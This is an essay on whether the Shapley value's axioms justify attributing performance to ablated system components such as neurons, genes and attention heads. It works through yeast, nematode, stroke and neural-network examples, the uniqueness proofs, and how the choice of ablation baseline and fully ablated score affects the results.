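# Whether the Shapley axioms suit attribution of outcomes to system components

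## How ablation experiments become a coalitional game

An ablation experiment switches off part of a system and measures how much worse the system then performs. Neuroscientists have long learned from brain damage in this way, which they call a lesion. Geneticists call deleting a gene a knockout. Researchers who study artificial neural networks mostly use "ablation" for disabling a neuron or a connection, but the word covers the other cases too. A component is any part that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a neuron, a connection, a gene or a brain region. People in all these fields want an attribution, which is one number per component for how much it contributes to what the whole system does.

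Cooperative game theory has a similar problem. Several people earn something together, every subgroup could have earned some known amount on its own, and the group needs a rule for dividing the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in the early 1950s. His rule credits each person with the amount their arrival adds to the group's total, averaged over all the orders in which people could arrive. This average, called the Shapley value, is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. In the early 2000s, researchers in neural computation began to apply it to components and kept the axioms as its justification. But Shapley wrote the axioms for players with a payoff to divide. Neurons and genes receive no payoff and have no claim to a fair share, so for components the axioms need a new defence based on what the experimenter wants to use the values for.

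### Why experimenters ablate in combinations

Ablating one component at a time, with the rest left intact, can miss the importance of components that have substitutes. If either of two neurons can perform a function alone, ablating just one changes nothing, and the experimenter concludes that neither matters, even though ablating both would abolish the function. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a ten-neuron network in which neurons 4 to 6 had overlapping roles, and they used the activity of neuron 10 as the measure of performance. Single lesions missed the importance of neurons 4 to 6. Recording activity instead of lesioning did no better, since it gave a high score to neuron 9, which had no effect on performance.

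Single ablations can mislead even without substitutes. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders (it averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play) and then ablated every neuron and every connection in turn. Ablating a connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Yet ablating all of neuron 0, including that connection and its ten others, hardly changed the score. Presumably the rest of neuron 0 lowers the score once the self-connection is gone, so removing the rest as well repairs the damage. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in brains the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted.

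The same difficulty occurs in current AI models. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models that take both images and text to name the main object in photographs. They then ablated attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the model's input, and measured the change in the logit, the model's raw score for its answer. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

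Small single effects could mean that heads substitute for one another, or that many heads each add a small independent share. A second result in the same study distinguishes these explanations. Kim and colleagues ranked the heads, then counted how many of the top ones they had to restore to a model with all heads ablated to regain 80% of its score, and how many they had to remove from the intact model to bring its score below 20%. If the heads' contributions simply added up, the two counts would agree, because removing the heads that supply 80% of the score would leave 20%. The second count was much larger, and the gap widened with the size of the model. So the heads overlap, and Kim and colleagues estimated their contributions from ablations of many heads at once.

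### The performance function

Ablating components in every combination produces a table of performance measurements. If N is the set of all n components, the performance function v(S) gives the performance measured for each subset S of N when the components in S are intact and all others are ablated. The table has 2ⁿ entries, including v(N) for the intact system and v(∅) for the system with every component ablated.

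This table already is a game in the technical sense. A coalitional game consists of a set of players and a function that assigns a number to each coalition of them, and nothing more. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, make the identification explicit: the components are the players, the intact ones form the coalition, and the measured performance is its worth. The step costs very little. It doesn't presuppose that components cooperate or have interests, only that performance is a single number and that the experimenter can tell intact from ablated. (Game theorists also set v(∅) = 0, as Kaufman and colleagues do, and a real system with everything switched off need not oblige.)

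The marginal contribution of component i to a set S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in performance when i is added. Each component has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for each set of the other components. The classical design measures only the single-knockout effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which is the performance lost when only i is removed from the full system. With five genes, this is one of the 16 marginal contributions of each gene.

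A third quantity describes the same table in terms of joint effects. The dividend of a set T, which game theorists name after John Harsanyi, is the part of performance that appears only when every member of T is intact. To compute it, take v(T) and subtract the dividends of all smaller sets inside T:

a(T) = v(T) − Σ a(U), summed over all U strictly inside T.

Summing the dividends recovers the table, because v(S) is the sum of a(T) over all subsets T of S. If two components are redundant, so that either is enough for full performance, v is 0 with both ablated and 1 otherwise. Each component alone has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1, which cancels the double counting. The effect of knocking out a single component is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain it. For each of the two redundant components this is 1 − 1 = 0, so an experimenter who lesions only one component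 at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

### From best fit to axioms

An attribution rule reduces the 2ⁿ entries of the table to n numbers. This loses much of the information, and it is difficult to decide which n numbers are the right ones. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first chose the numbers that best predicted performance. They assigned each neuron a contribution, summed the contributions of the intact neurons, passed the sum through an increasing function, and adjusted both the contributions and the function to fit the measured performances as closely as possible. For their ten-neuron network, they trained the procedure on 64 of the 1,024 combinations, and its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated with actual performance at 0.9978. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, developed the idea into functional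 contribution analysis, which also chooses the contributions that best predict the outcome of multiple lesions.

Contributions of this sort are only as good as the form of the predictor. With one fixed weight per neuron and a curve that never falls, the predictor cannot represent a neuron that helps in one context and harms in another, although components like the self-connection of neuron 0 suggest that this happens. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) dropped the best fit and defined a contribution as the Shapley value of the performance function. They called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, or MSA, and tested it on a model of a neural circuit and on data from reversible deactivation. The 2005 paper, which shares several authors with theirs and abbreviates the method MPA, justifies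 preferring it to error minimization on the grounds that it rests on axioms and yields a unique assignment. On this view, the axioms are what make the resulting numbers contributions, and MSA uses prediction only to fill in missing entries of the table.

Write φᵢ(v) for the number that a rule gives to component i. The four axioms are:

- Efficiency. The numbers sum to the whole difference between the intact and the fully ablated system: Σφᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
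- Symmetry. Two components with the same marginal contributions everywhere get the same number. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Dummy. If the marginal contribution of i is the same constant k whatever else is intact, then φᵢ(v) = k. A component that never matters therefore gets zero.
- Additivity. For two performance functions v and w on the same components, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w). If an experimenter scores a system on two tasks and adds the scores, each component's number for the total is the sum of its numbers for the tasks.

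The wording and number of these axioms vary considerably between papers. Shapley used three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. His efficiency axiom requires the shares of the players in T to sum to v(T), for any set T containing every player who ever affects a coalition's value. If T is everybody, this is ordinary efficiency. If T is everybody except one irrelevant player, the others' shares have the same total, so that player must get zero. Many authors state the dummy axiom only for such irrelevant players. The broader version, in which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets exactly that amount, follows from the zero version given efficiency and additivity. The difference therefore matters only for rules that violate one of those two axioms. More confusingly, Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" to mean that the contributions sum to the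 intact network's performance, which is efficiency. Their list omits additivity in Shapley's sense, though his uniqueness proof depends on it.

The rule that satisfies all four axioms is

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(Pᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(R)) ], summed over all n! orders R,

where Pᵢ(R) is the set of components that come before i in the order R. In laboratory terms: start from the fully ablated system, restore the components one at a time in a random order, note how much performance changes when i comes back, and average over all orders. Many orders put the same set S in front of i, so one can also group them by S, which is the form that *Neuron Shapley* (2020), an application to the neurons of deep networks, uses. Each set S then carries the weight 1/n divided by the number of sets of its size that lack i. In other words, every size of set from 0 to n − 1 has the same total say in the average.

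Dividends give a third form, the most convenient one for calculation by hand:

φᵢ(v) = Σ a(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

When components return in a random order, the dividend of T appears when the last member of T returns, and each member is equally likely to be last. So the Shapley value splits every dividend equally among its members, whereas the single-knockout effect credits each member with the full amount. The two redundant components each get a Shapley value of 1 − ½ = ½.

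### What researchers have used it on

The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so exact calculation soon becomes infeasible. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 orderings of the components instead of using them all. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants of MSA for larger systems and tested them on controllers of up to 100 neural elements. In artificial networks, experimenters can run any combination they choose. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit and colleagues (2025) applied MSA to models as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a large language model, and they report that some of its parts specialize in particular languages.

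Biologists mostly have to work with whatever combinations are available. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed published experiments on the nematode *C. elegans* in which a laser had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons. The data covered 31 of the 256 combinations of eight pairs, and they predicted the rest. One pair, ASH, had a negative value, which means that worms would on average find the attractant more successfully without it. In stroke patients, the disease determines which combinations can be observed. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* treats 11 bundles of nerve fibres as players, together with one element for the rest of the brain, and each patient's pattern of damage as a configuration. A later stroke study, *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, warns that MSA in practice depends heavily on the predictor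 used for missing combinations, and that dependencies within the lesion data can bias it. The axioms don't protect against these problems, because they only guarantee properties of the numbers relative to v, even if half of v is guesswork.

### Five yeast genes

The other data set in the 2005 paper is small enough to work through. When ultraviolet light damages a yeast cell's DNA, the enzyme that copies the DNA (a polymerase) stalls at the damaged spot. Kaufman and colleagues describe a hypothesis that the cell then modifies PCNA, a ring-shaped protein that clamps the polymerase to the strand, and swaps in a different polymerase that can copy past the damage. The study covers five genes of this repair system. The cell needs *RAD18* to modify the clamp, and *REV3* encodes an alternative polymerase. *RAD24*, *ELG1* and *CTF18* encode proteins that may load the clamp onto the DNA.

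Performance was survival after ultraviolet irradiation: the number of surviving colonies relative to the unmodified strain, on a scale from zero to one. Five genes make 32 combinations, of which the experimenters had measured 21. A regression method predicted the full set. To check it, Kaufman and colleagues held out one measurement at a time and predicted it from the others, and these predictions explained 79.6% of the variance in the data. They then computed the dividends of all 32 sets, discarded those that were statistically insignificant or small, and arrived at a compact function:

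F = e(0.26d + 0.17c + 0.12a + 0.20dc + 0.15da + 0.10ca)

The letter e stands for *RAD18*, d for *REV3*, c for *RAD24* and a for *ELG1*, and each is 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it is knocked out. The function has six terms when multiplied out, and their coefficients are the dividends. For example, the pair *RAD18* and *REV3* has a dividend of 0.26. Adding *RAD24* to that pair contributes 0.17 together with *RAD18* and another 0.20 that requires all three genes. Every term includes *RAD18*, and the terms sum to 1 when all four genes are intact.

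Kaufman and colleagues do not print the single-knockout effects or the Shapley values of this compact function. The figures below are arithmetic on it.

| Gene | Single-knockout effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| *RAD18* | 1.00 | 0.425 |
| *REV3* | 0.61 | 0.247 |
| *RAD24* | 0.47 | 0.185 |
| *ELG1* | 0.37 | 0.143 |
| Sum | 2.45 | 1.000 |

Knocking out *REV3* removes the three terms that contain d, so the loss is 0.26 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.61. To get its Shapley value, we divide each of these terms by the number of genes in it, counting *RAD18*, which gives 0.26/2 + 0.20/3 + 0.15/3 ≈ 0.247. Averaging what each gene adds over all 24 orders of return gives the same Shapley values but takes more steps. For example, if the genes return in the order *RAD24*, *RAD18*, *REV3*, *ELG1*, they add 0, 0.17, 0.46 and 0.37. If *RAD18* returns last, it adds the whole 1.00 and the others add 0.

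The single-knockout effects sum to 2.45 because they count each two-gene term twice and each three-gene term three times. Redundancy would push the sum below 1, but the compact function has none, because all six dividends are positive. The function is also a rather mild test of single knockouts. Scaled to sum to one, their effects are 0.41, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15, which match the Shapley values in ranking and nearly match them in proportion. Every term has two or three members, so dividing by the number of members changes the balance between genes very little.

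Kaufman and colleagues learned about the repair system mostly from the dividends. *RAD24* and *ELG1* each have a term with *RAD18* alone, so they must contribute by some route that does not need the *REV3* polymerase. The researchers inferred that at least one other polymerase takes part, and named the one encoded by *RAD30* as a good candidate. The Shapley values alone would not have suggested this, since they combine a gene's terms into one number.

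The fifth gene, *CTF18*, has no term in the compact function, so by the dummy axiom it gets zero. Its share in the full function, before pruning, was 4%. Kaufman and colleagues explain that it contributes a little across many insignificant terms and has no major role in any. Small terms can add up to a real effect, and the researchers argue that prediction errors tend to cancel in the averaging if the predictor is unbiased. But 11 of the 32 combinations were predicted, and the predictor left a fifth of the variance unexplained when checked on the other 21, so the 4% could also be noise.

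## Why the four axioms single out the Shapley value

The Shapley value divided each term of the yeast genes' compact function equally among the genes in that term. The four axioms permit no other division, as the short proof below shows in full.

### The proof

The standard version, as set out by Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, builds every performance function out of very simple ones. Choose a set T of components, and let u_T(S) be 1 if every member of T is intact and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a unanimity game. Any performance function is a weighted sum of such games, and the weights are the dividends:

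v = Σ a(T)·u_T, summed over all sets T.

This is the earlier sum of dividends in another notation, because u_T(S) equals 1 exactly when T is a subset of S. The empty set contributes the constant v(∅), which no component affects, so the dummy axiom gives every component zero for it.

Now consider a single term, such as the 0.26 that requires both *RAD18* and *REV3*. It describes an imaginary yeast cell whose survival is 0.26 if both genes are intact and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine the numbers for this cell in three steps, and a fourth returns to the real one:

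1. *RAD24*, *ELG1* and *CTF18* never change this cell's survival, so the dummy axiom gives them zero.
2. By efficiency, all the numbers sum to 0.26, so *RAD18* and *REV3* have 0.26 between them.
3. Each of the two has the same marginal contributions as the other, so by symmetry each gets 0.13.
4. The same argument gives each member of any set T the amount a(T)/|T|. By additivity, a gene's number for the real cell is the sum of its numbers for the terms.

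The result is the dividend form of the Shapley value, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value does satisfy them, which is easier to see when it is written as a component's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the components could return. In every order the marginal contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages do too. A component that always adds k adds k on average. Marginal contributions to v + w are the marginal contributions to v plus those to w, so the averages add too. If two components have the same marginal contributions everywhere, exchanging their places in every order exchanges their contributions, so their averages are equal.

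Casajus shows that all four axioms are needed by giving, for each one, a rule that violates it and satisfies the other three. He uses a narrow dummy axiom, which covers only components that never affect the outcome, so two of his rules need changing to fit the broader version used here. The figures in the table are calculated by applying the resulting rules to the compact yeast function.

| Axiom violated | Rule | *RAD18* | *REV3* | *RAD24* | *ELG1* | *CTF18* |
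|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 0.425 | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.143 | 0 |
| Dummy | Equal shares of the total for all | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Efficiency | Single-knockout effect | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.470 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Symmetry | Weighted shares of each dividend, with *RAD18* counting double | 0.592 | 0.174 | 0.132 | 0.103 | 0 |
| Additivity | Constant contributions paid as they are, the rest shared equally among the other components | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

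Applied to each of the six terms separately, the last rule splits the term equally among its members. Each gene's shares then add up to its Shapley value, which differs from the number the rule gives when applied to the whole function. So without additivity, a gene's number can depend on whether the experimenter analyses the function whole or in pieces.

The pieces are rather odd, though. For two redundant components the decomposition is u₁ + u₂ − u₁₂, where u₁₂ requires both, and the last piece describes a system whose performance falls to −1 when both components are intact. Nobody will ever measure such a system, so it is unclear why a rule should have to satisfy the axioms on it. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) reduces this worry by showing that the axioms need to hold only for functions built by adding and subtracting v and its subgames, which are the versions of v with some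 components permanently ablated. An experimenter can calculate all of these from the one table. Systems that simply pass or fail a task raise a further problem, because the sum of two pass-or-fail functions can equal 2 and is then no longer pass-or-fail. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* shows that an axiomatic foundation is possible within pass-or-fail games too.

### Young's theorem

A single condition can replace both additivity and the dummy axiom. Young proved this in a 1982 working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, though the theorem is usually cited from the 1985 journal version. His condition, strong monotonicity, applies to any two performance functions v and w. If component i's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large under v as under w, then φᵢ(v) must be at least as large as φᵢ(w). The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric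 rule that satisfies this condition. Young observes that his proof needs only a weaker condition, which Casajus calls marginality. It requires φᵢ(v) to equal φᵢ(w) if i has the same marginal contributions under v and w.

A simple way to prove the theorem, which Casajus suggests to his students, is by induction on the number of nonzero dividends. The yeast function shows how it works. To find the number for *REV3*, delete the three terms that lack it. The marginal contributions of *REV3* don't change, so by marginality its number doesn't either. What remains is

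e(0.26d + 0.20dc + 0.15da),

which sums to 0.61. In this smaller function *RAD24* (c) appears only in the 0.20 term, so it gets the same number as if that term were alone. The three genes in the term are then interchangeable, which gives *RAD24* a third of 0.20, or 0.067. *ELG1* (a) gets a third of 0.15, or 0.05, in the same way. Efficiency leaves 0.493 for *RAD18* and *REV3*. Both appear in every remaining term, so losing either abolishes everything, and symmetry gives each half. *REV3* therefore gets 0.247, its Shapley value, and the argument never had to add two performance functions.

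Marginality is weaker than the combination of the dummy and additivity axioms, which it replaces. If component i has the same marginal contributions under v and w, its marginal contributions in v − w are all zero. The dummy axiom then gives it zero in v − w, so additivity makes its attributions under v and w equal. But a rule can satisfy marginality without being additive, as in Casajus's example, which gives each component the square of its performance on its own.

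Young's condition seems the better starting point for measurement. An experimenter can defend it without appealing to fairness, because a measurement of a component should depend on what that component does. If, in each genetic background, *RAD24* changes survival by the same amount in two yeast strains, it should get the same value in both, even if one strain survives better for unrelated reasons. Under strong monotonicity, the value also should not fall when the gene's effects grow. The experimenter can apply both conditions without deciding what the sum of two kinds of performance would mean.

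But marginality protects a component's number only from changes that do not interact with the component. If a second gene evolves into a backup for *RAD24*, the marginal contributions of *RAD24* shrink and its number goes down. Young's theorem also relies more on efficiency and symmetry. The single-knockout effect is symmetric and strongly monotone, so only efficiency excludes it. Symmetry is just as necessary, although the paper that introduced SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions with Shapley values, claimed otherwise. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample in which the output is the product of three inputs. Adding the inputs in one fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes gives the last input practically all the credit and the others none, yet this method satisfies all the remaining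 conditions. Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves that the theorem also holds when the performance functions are restricted to various well-known subclasses.

### Fair shares and measurements

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley introduced his axioms to define a player's expected pay-off, and Young writes of players' claims and allocations. The axioms have familiar defences when people are dividing what they earned together. A group should distribute everything it earned and can't distribute more. Equally productive members have equal claims, and someone who takes part in two ventures collects from both. The dummy axiom is more contestable because a group might well want some solidarity with unproductive players, which the axiom excludes, as Casajus notes.

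None of these defences applies to genes and neurons, because they have no claim to a share of the outcome. If the axioms apply to components at all, they must apply as properties of a measuring instrument, and some are easier to defend on those terms than others. An instrument should read zero when there is nothing to detect, which supports the dummy axiom. Its readings should not depend on how the experimenter labelled the components, which supports symmetry.

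Yet besides ruling out the influence of labels, symmetry in the proof also splits the 0.26 equally between *RAD18* and *REV3*. Knocking out either gene removes the whole 0.26, so nothing in the experiment determines how much of it belongs to each. An equal split is a sensible way to settle a dispute between two claimants. But here the 0.13 is a convention for reporting a joint effect as two numbers, so a more sensitive assay could not correct it to 0.15.

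Sundararajan and Najmi defend the other two axioms on grounds closer to measurement, though for a model's input features rather than its components. They treat efficiency as part of the question because the aim is to divide up the whole difference in output. They want linearity, which includes additivity, because attribution imposes a linear description on the model and should at least preserve whatever is already linear. Both reasons depend on the experimenter wanting a breakdown of the total. An experimenter who only wants to know which gene's loss would harm the cell most has no obvious need for that breakdown.

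The researchers who developed MSA are more confident. Keinan and colleagues call their method "axiomatic, scalable, and rigorous". Kaufman and colleagues consider its axiomatic foundation "well suited for the analysis of biological data" and use the Shapley value as the "unique fair measure" of an element's contribution. They add that it has an intuitive meaning, the average marginal importance of an element, and that it is based on actual perturbations, which can reveal causes where correlations may mislead.

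Most of this reasoning would justify any explicit average of marginal contributions. Because the Shapley value is unique, two laboratories with the same table will report the same numbers, but they would also agree if they used any other fixed formula, including the single-knockout effect. No other formula satisfies all four axioms, which is a reason to use the Shapley value only for someone who wants all four properties. Calling the value "fair" does not add a reason, because fairness is a relation between claimants, and the components of a system are not claimants.

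Kaufman and colleagues' use of the Shapley values is a better argument for the axioms. For the nematode data, they compared four attractant tasks using a matrix of the contributions of eight neuron pairs to each task. Worms appeared to process chlorine quite differently from cAMP and biotin, although earlier researchers had thought the three similar. Serotonin processing was spread more evenly over the neurons than processing of the other attractants. Such comparisons need a rule that treats every task alike and gives nothing to uninvolved neurons. Efficiency helps a little, since it makes each number a share of a total, but one can also scale single-knockout effects to sum to one.

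### The axioms do not choose the performance function

All of the above takes v as given. In an artificial network, however, the experimenter must choose what an ablated neuron outputs instead of its normal activity, and different choices produce different games.

Suppose a network's output is the product of the activities of two neurons, A and B. On the input of interest, A has activity 3, compared with an average of 1 over all inputs. B has activity 2 on every input, so the intact network outputs 6 on the input of interest. Two common ways to ablate a neuron are to set its activity to zero and to set it to its average.

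| | Ablation by zeroing | Ablation by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both ablated | 0 | 2 |
| Output with only A intact | 0 | 6 |
| Output with only B intact | 0 | 2 |
| Output with both intact | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of A | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley value of B | 3 | 0 |

With zeroing, the two neurons are symmetric, so the axioms require equal values for them. With the mean, B is a dummy because its replacement is identical to its normal activity, so its value must be zero. Each column is the only attribution that satisfies the axioms for its v. Zeroing shows what would happen if a neuron died, whereas using the mean shows how much its response to this particular input matters. Both are legitimate questions, and the axioms don't determine which one to ask.

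Researchers who attribute predictions to input features met this problem earlier. By 2019, Sundararajan and Najmi had listed several published ways of switching a feature off, which gave very different results, and concluded that this made the uniqueness result "meaningless". That word is too strong for the theorem itself, which remains true for each v separately, but it is fair for the claim to have found the one correct attribution.

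Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In the data, x is 5 only when y is also 5. If one switches off y by averaging over the cases that match the remaining feature, then x = 5 implies y = 5, and x gets half the credit. The dummy axiom still holds for v, because x changes v, but it no longer implies anything about whether the model uses x. The same method also gave nonzero attributions to seven of the ten features in a linear model of diabetes progression, although those seven had no influence on its predictions. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state the axioms for the model itself and add further ones, which yields a unique method that replaces absent features with baseline values, though the user still has to choose the baseline.

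The same error can occur with components. If an experimenter replaced the activity of ablated neurons with the activity expected from the intact ones, a neuron could receive credit merely for correlating with an important one. This would probably happen to neuron 9 in the ten-neuron network, which scored highly on recorded activity but had no effect on performance.

Recent work has not settled how to choose v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution and says studies should report it. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that the axioms govern only how a rule aggregates the table, and that no rule can correct a badly chosen v. It also argues that efficiency is the only axiom worth insisting on.

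One of their examples suggests that the choice of rule can sometimes compensate for v. A model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which has correlation ρ with the first, and v is the share of the output's variance that a set of features explains. The Shapley value credits the unused feature with ρ²/4, while a proportional rule applied to the same v gives it zero. The proportional rule is based on how much v falls when each feature alone is removed, and removing the unused feature doesn't change v. In an ablation experiment, the lack of change is weaker evidence that a component is unused, because removing only a component that has a backup also has no effect.

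## Efficiency when the fully ablated system has no meaningful output

By the efficiency axiom, the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the score with every component ablated. Game theorists set v(∅) to zero, but a network without working neurons still produces an output that someone has to score. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, propose an alternative to the Shapley value that takes less computation to explain model predictions. They warn that v(∅) is generally not zero when the players are input features, and that it "must be treated explicitly". The same applies when the players are components, and it is then often unclear what v(∅) means.

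### What the fully ablated system does

Sometimes v(∅) is a true zero. *Getting Started*, the tutorial for the MSA software package msapy, uses a toy system of four elements that contribute 50, 100, 200 and −30 to a total, plus some noise. With all four ablated there is nothing to add up, so the Shapley values sum to the intact system's activity of about 320. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) ablated genes in a computer model of yeast metabolism and measured the growth that remained possible. Yeast without any metabolic genes does not grow, so zero is the right score.

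A fully ablated classifier usually falls to chance accuracy. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) gives an example of a network layer with three nodes. Accuracy is 90% with all three intact and 10% with all three removed, so efficiency requires their values to sum to 80 points. The paper gives the values as 25, 25 and 30.3, but the last must be 30. It also writes the contribution of the first node to join as v({n₁}) − v(∅) = v({n₁}), which is true only if v(∅) is zero. In the example v(∅) is 10%, so node 1, which reaches 55% on its own, contributes 45 points.

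Chance performance has a clear interpretation, but a fully ablated network does not always guess at random. In *Neuron Shapley*, ablating a filter (a pattern detector in an image network) means fixing its output at its average over many images. With all filters ablated, the network gives the same answer for every image. One network in the study classifies faces by gender, on a test set split 40% to 60% between the two classes. When fully ablated, it scores 40% or 60%, depending on which class it always predicts. The intact network scores 98%, so the filters' Shapley values must sum to either 58 or 38 percentage points. This 20-point difference does not reflect how well any filter detects its pattern.

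In clinical data, a score of zero can be a coding convention. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* codes movement as 1 if it is normal and 0 if it is pathological, so presumably a patient with a weak arm and a patient with a paralysed one can both score 0. The score with every region lesioned, v(∅), can also be a prediction. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) divided each hemisphere of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations of lesioned and intact regions. They had 77 lesion patterns for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right, and trained a model to predict the scores of all 256 combinations. In the version they recommend, a region counts as lesioned if its damage exceeds the median for that region. So v(∅) is the model's guess about a hemisphere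 with above-median damage in every region, which is quite different from a hemisphere in which nothing works.

### How the floor affects the values

Suppose v(∅) rises by δ and every other entry in the table stays the same. Only one marginal contribution of component i involves v(∅), namely v({i}) − v(∅), which counts when i is the first component to return. This happens in 1/n of the orders, so φᵢ falls by δ/n. Every component loses the same amount, and neither the ranking nor the gaps between components change. The percentage shares do change, because the new share of i is

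(φᵢ − δ/n) / (v(N) − v(∅) − δ).

As long as the total stays positive, a higher floor increases every share above 1/n, decreases every share below it, and leaves a share of exactly 1/n unchanged. In the three-node example, raising the floor from 10% to 40% changes the values from 25, 25 and 30 to 15, 15 and 20, so the third node's share rises from 37.5% to 40%.

The shift of δ/n comes from efficiency and equal treatment, and has little to do with averaging over orders. Hiraki and colleagues' rule, for example, uses no orders. It averages what a component adds on its own and what the intact system loses without it, then divides the rest of the total equally among the components that are active in either comparison. If all components are active, raising v(∅) by δ again lowers each number by δ/n. An experimenter who wants the numbers to add up to the total therefore has to care about v(∅) under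 this rule too.

Adding a constant to every entry of the table doesn't change the Shapley values, because it cancels in every marginal contribution. Subtracting a measured floor from all the scores is therefore harmless, but setting only v(∅) to zero by convention is a mistake. If one node in the three-node example never affected accuracy, the system would still score 10% with only that node intact. With v(∅) set to zero, the node would seem to add 10 points whenever it came first, and would get a Shapley value of 3.3 instead of zero.

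The ranking is also more likely to change if an experimenter rescores every dead system, not only the fully ablated one. In the compact yeast function, every strain without *RAD18* has a survival of zero. If all of these strains had scored 0.3 instead, the value of *RAD18* would fall from 0.425 to 0.125, and the other genes' values would stay the same. *RAD18* would drop from first to last among the function's four genes.

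Heavily damaged systems also affect the Shapley value directly, because the average gives every set size the same total weight. In a network of 19 neurons, such as Fakhar and Hilgetag's, the effect of adding a neuron to the fully ablated network counts as much as the effect of removing it from the intact one, and in 10 of the 19 possible set sizes at most half of the other neurons are working. If networks this damaged produce arbitrary outputs, much of the average consists of differences between arbitrary numbers.

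The problem is smaller if all the heavily damaged systems have zero output. In the metabolic model, 101 of the 619 genes are essential, meaning that the loss of any one is lethal. A non-essential gene can add to growth only if it returns after all 101, which happens in one order out of 102. By then, on average, only about five of the other 517 non-essential genes are still missing. So although the formula weights all levels of damage equally, the growth rates that affect a non-essential gene's value come mostly from nearly intact yeast. Deutscher and colleagues found that the essential genes hold 94.8% of the total contribution, so the last essential gene to return restores 94.8% of growth on average.

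### The floor of the game-playing network

The score after full ablation is less clear for a network that plays a video game. Fakhar and Hilgetag write that the Shapley values of their Space Invaders network sum to its intact score of 337, and that an element with a value of 80 therefore accounts for 23% of performance. This is correct only if the fully ablated network scores zero. They report three other scores that could serve as the baseline: 148 for random play, 175 for the network when it receives noise instead of the game, and 129 for the network with its connection weights shuffled. The table shows what a value of 80 would amount to in each case.

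| Assumed v(∅) | Points to share | Share of a value of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 337 | 24% |
| 129 (shuffled weights) | 208 | 38% |
| 148 (random play) | 189 | 42% |
| 175 (noise as input) | 162 | 49% |

The value stays at 80 in the table because Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated their values from measured differences. If they had instead entered zero for v(∅) and later corrected it to 148, the correction would have lowered the value of each of the 19 neurons by 7.8 points, and the 80 would have become 72, or 38% of the total.

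None of the three floors is the score of the fully ablated network, which Fakhar and Hilgetag do not report. They ablated a connection by stopping it from passing on values, and a neuron by disabling all its connections. With everything disabled, the output neurons receive no input, so their activity presumably depends only on fixed settings such as their biases. The network would then choose the same action, out of six, in every frame. It should score nothing if that action is "no action", but constant firing would probably hit some aliens.

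One of its sanity checks, however, suggests that the fully ablated network scores about 175. Fakhar and Hilgetag repeated the analysis of the connections on the network that received noise, which scored 175. They expected no connection to contribute and found none of considerable importance. If the fully ablated network scored zero, the connections' values would have had to sum to 175, but they were near zero. The input makes no difference once all connections are disabled, so the fully ablated network should have the same score in the original analysis.

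On this reasoning, the components share about 162 points, so a value of 80 would be roughly half of the total. The estimate is loose, because the individually unremarkable values of 51 connections could still add up to dozens of points. Subtracting the sum of the original Shapley values from 337 would give a better estimate.

### Reasons to keep efficiency

A ranking does not need efficiency. Il Idrissi and colleagues insist on efficiency for explaining a model's output because it ties the attribution to the quantity under study. They suggest that SHAP became popular mainly because it breaks down a prediction, and less because of how the Shapley value averages. The argument carries over to components. If a classifier is 80 points better than chance, an efficient rule divides those 80 points among its parts.

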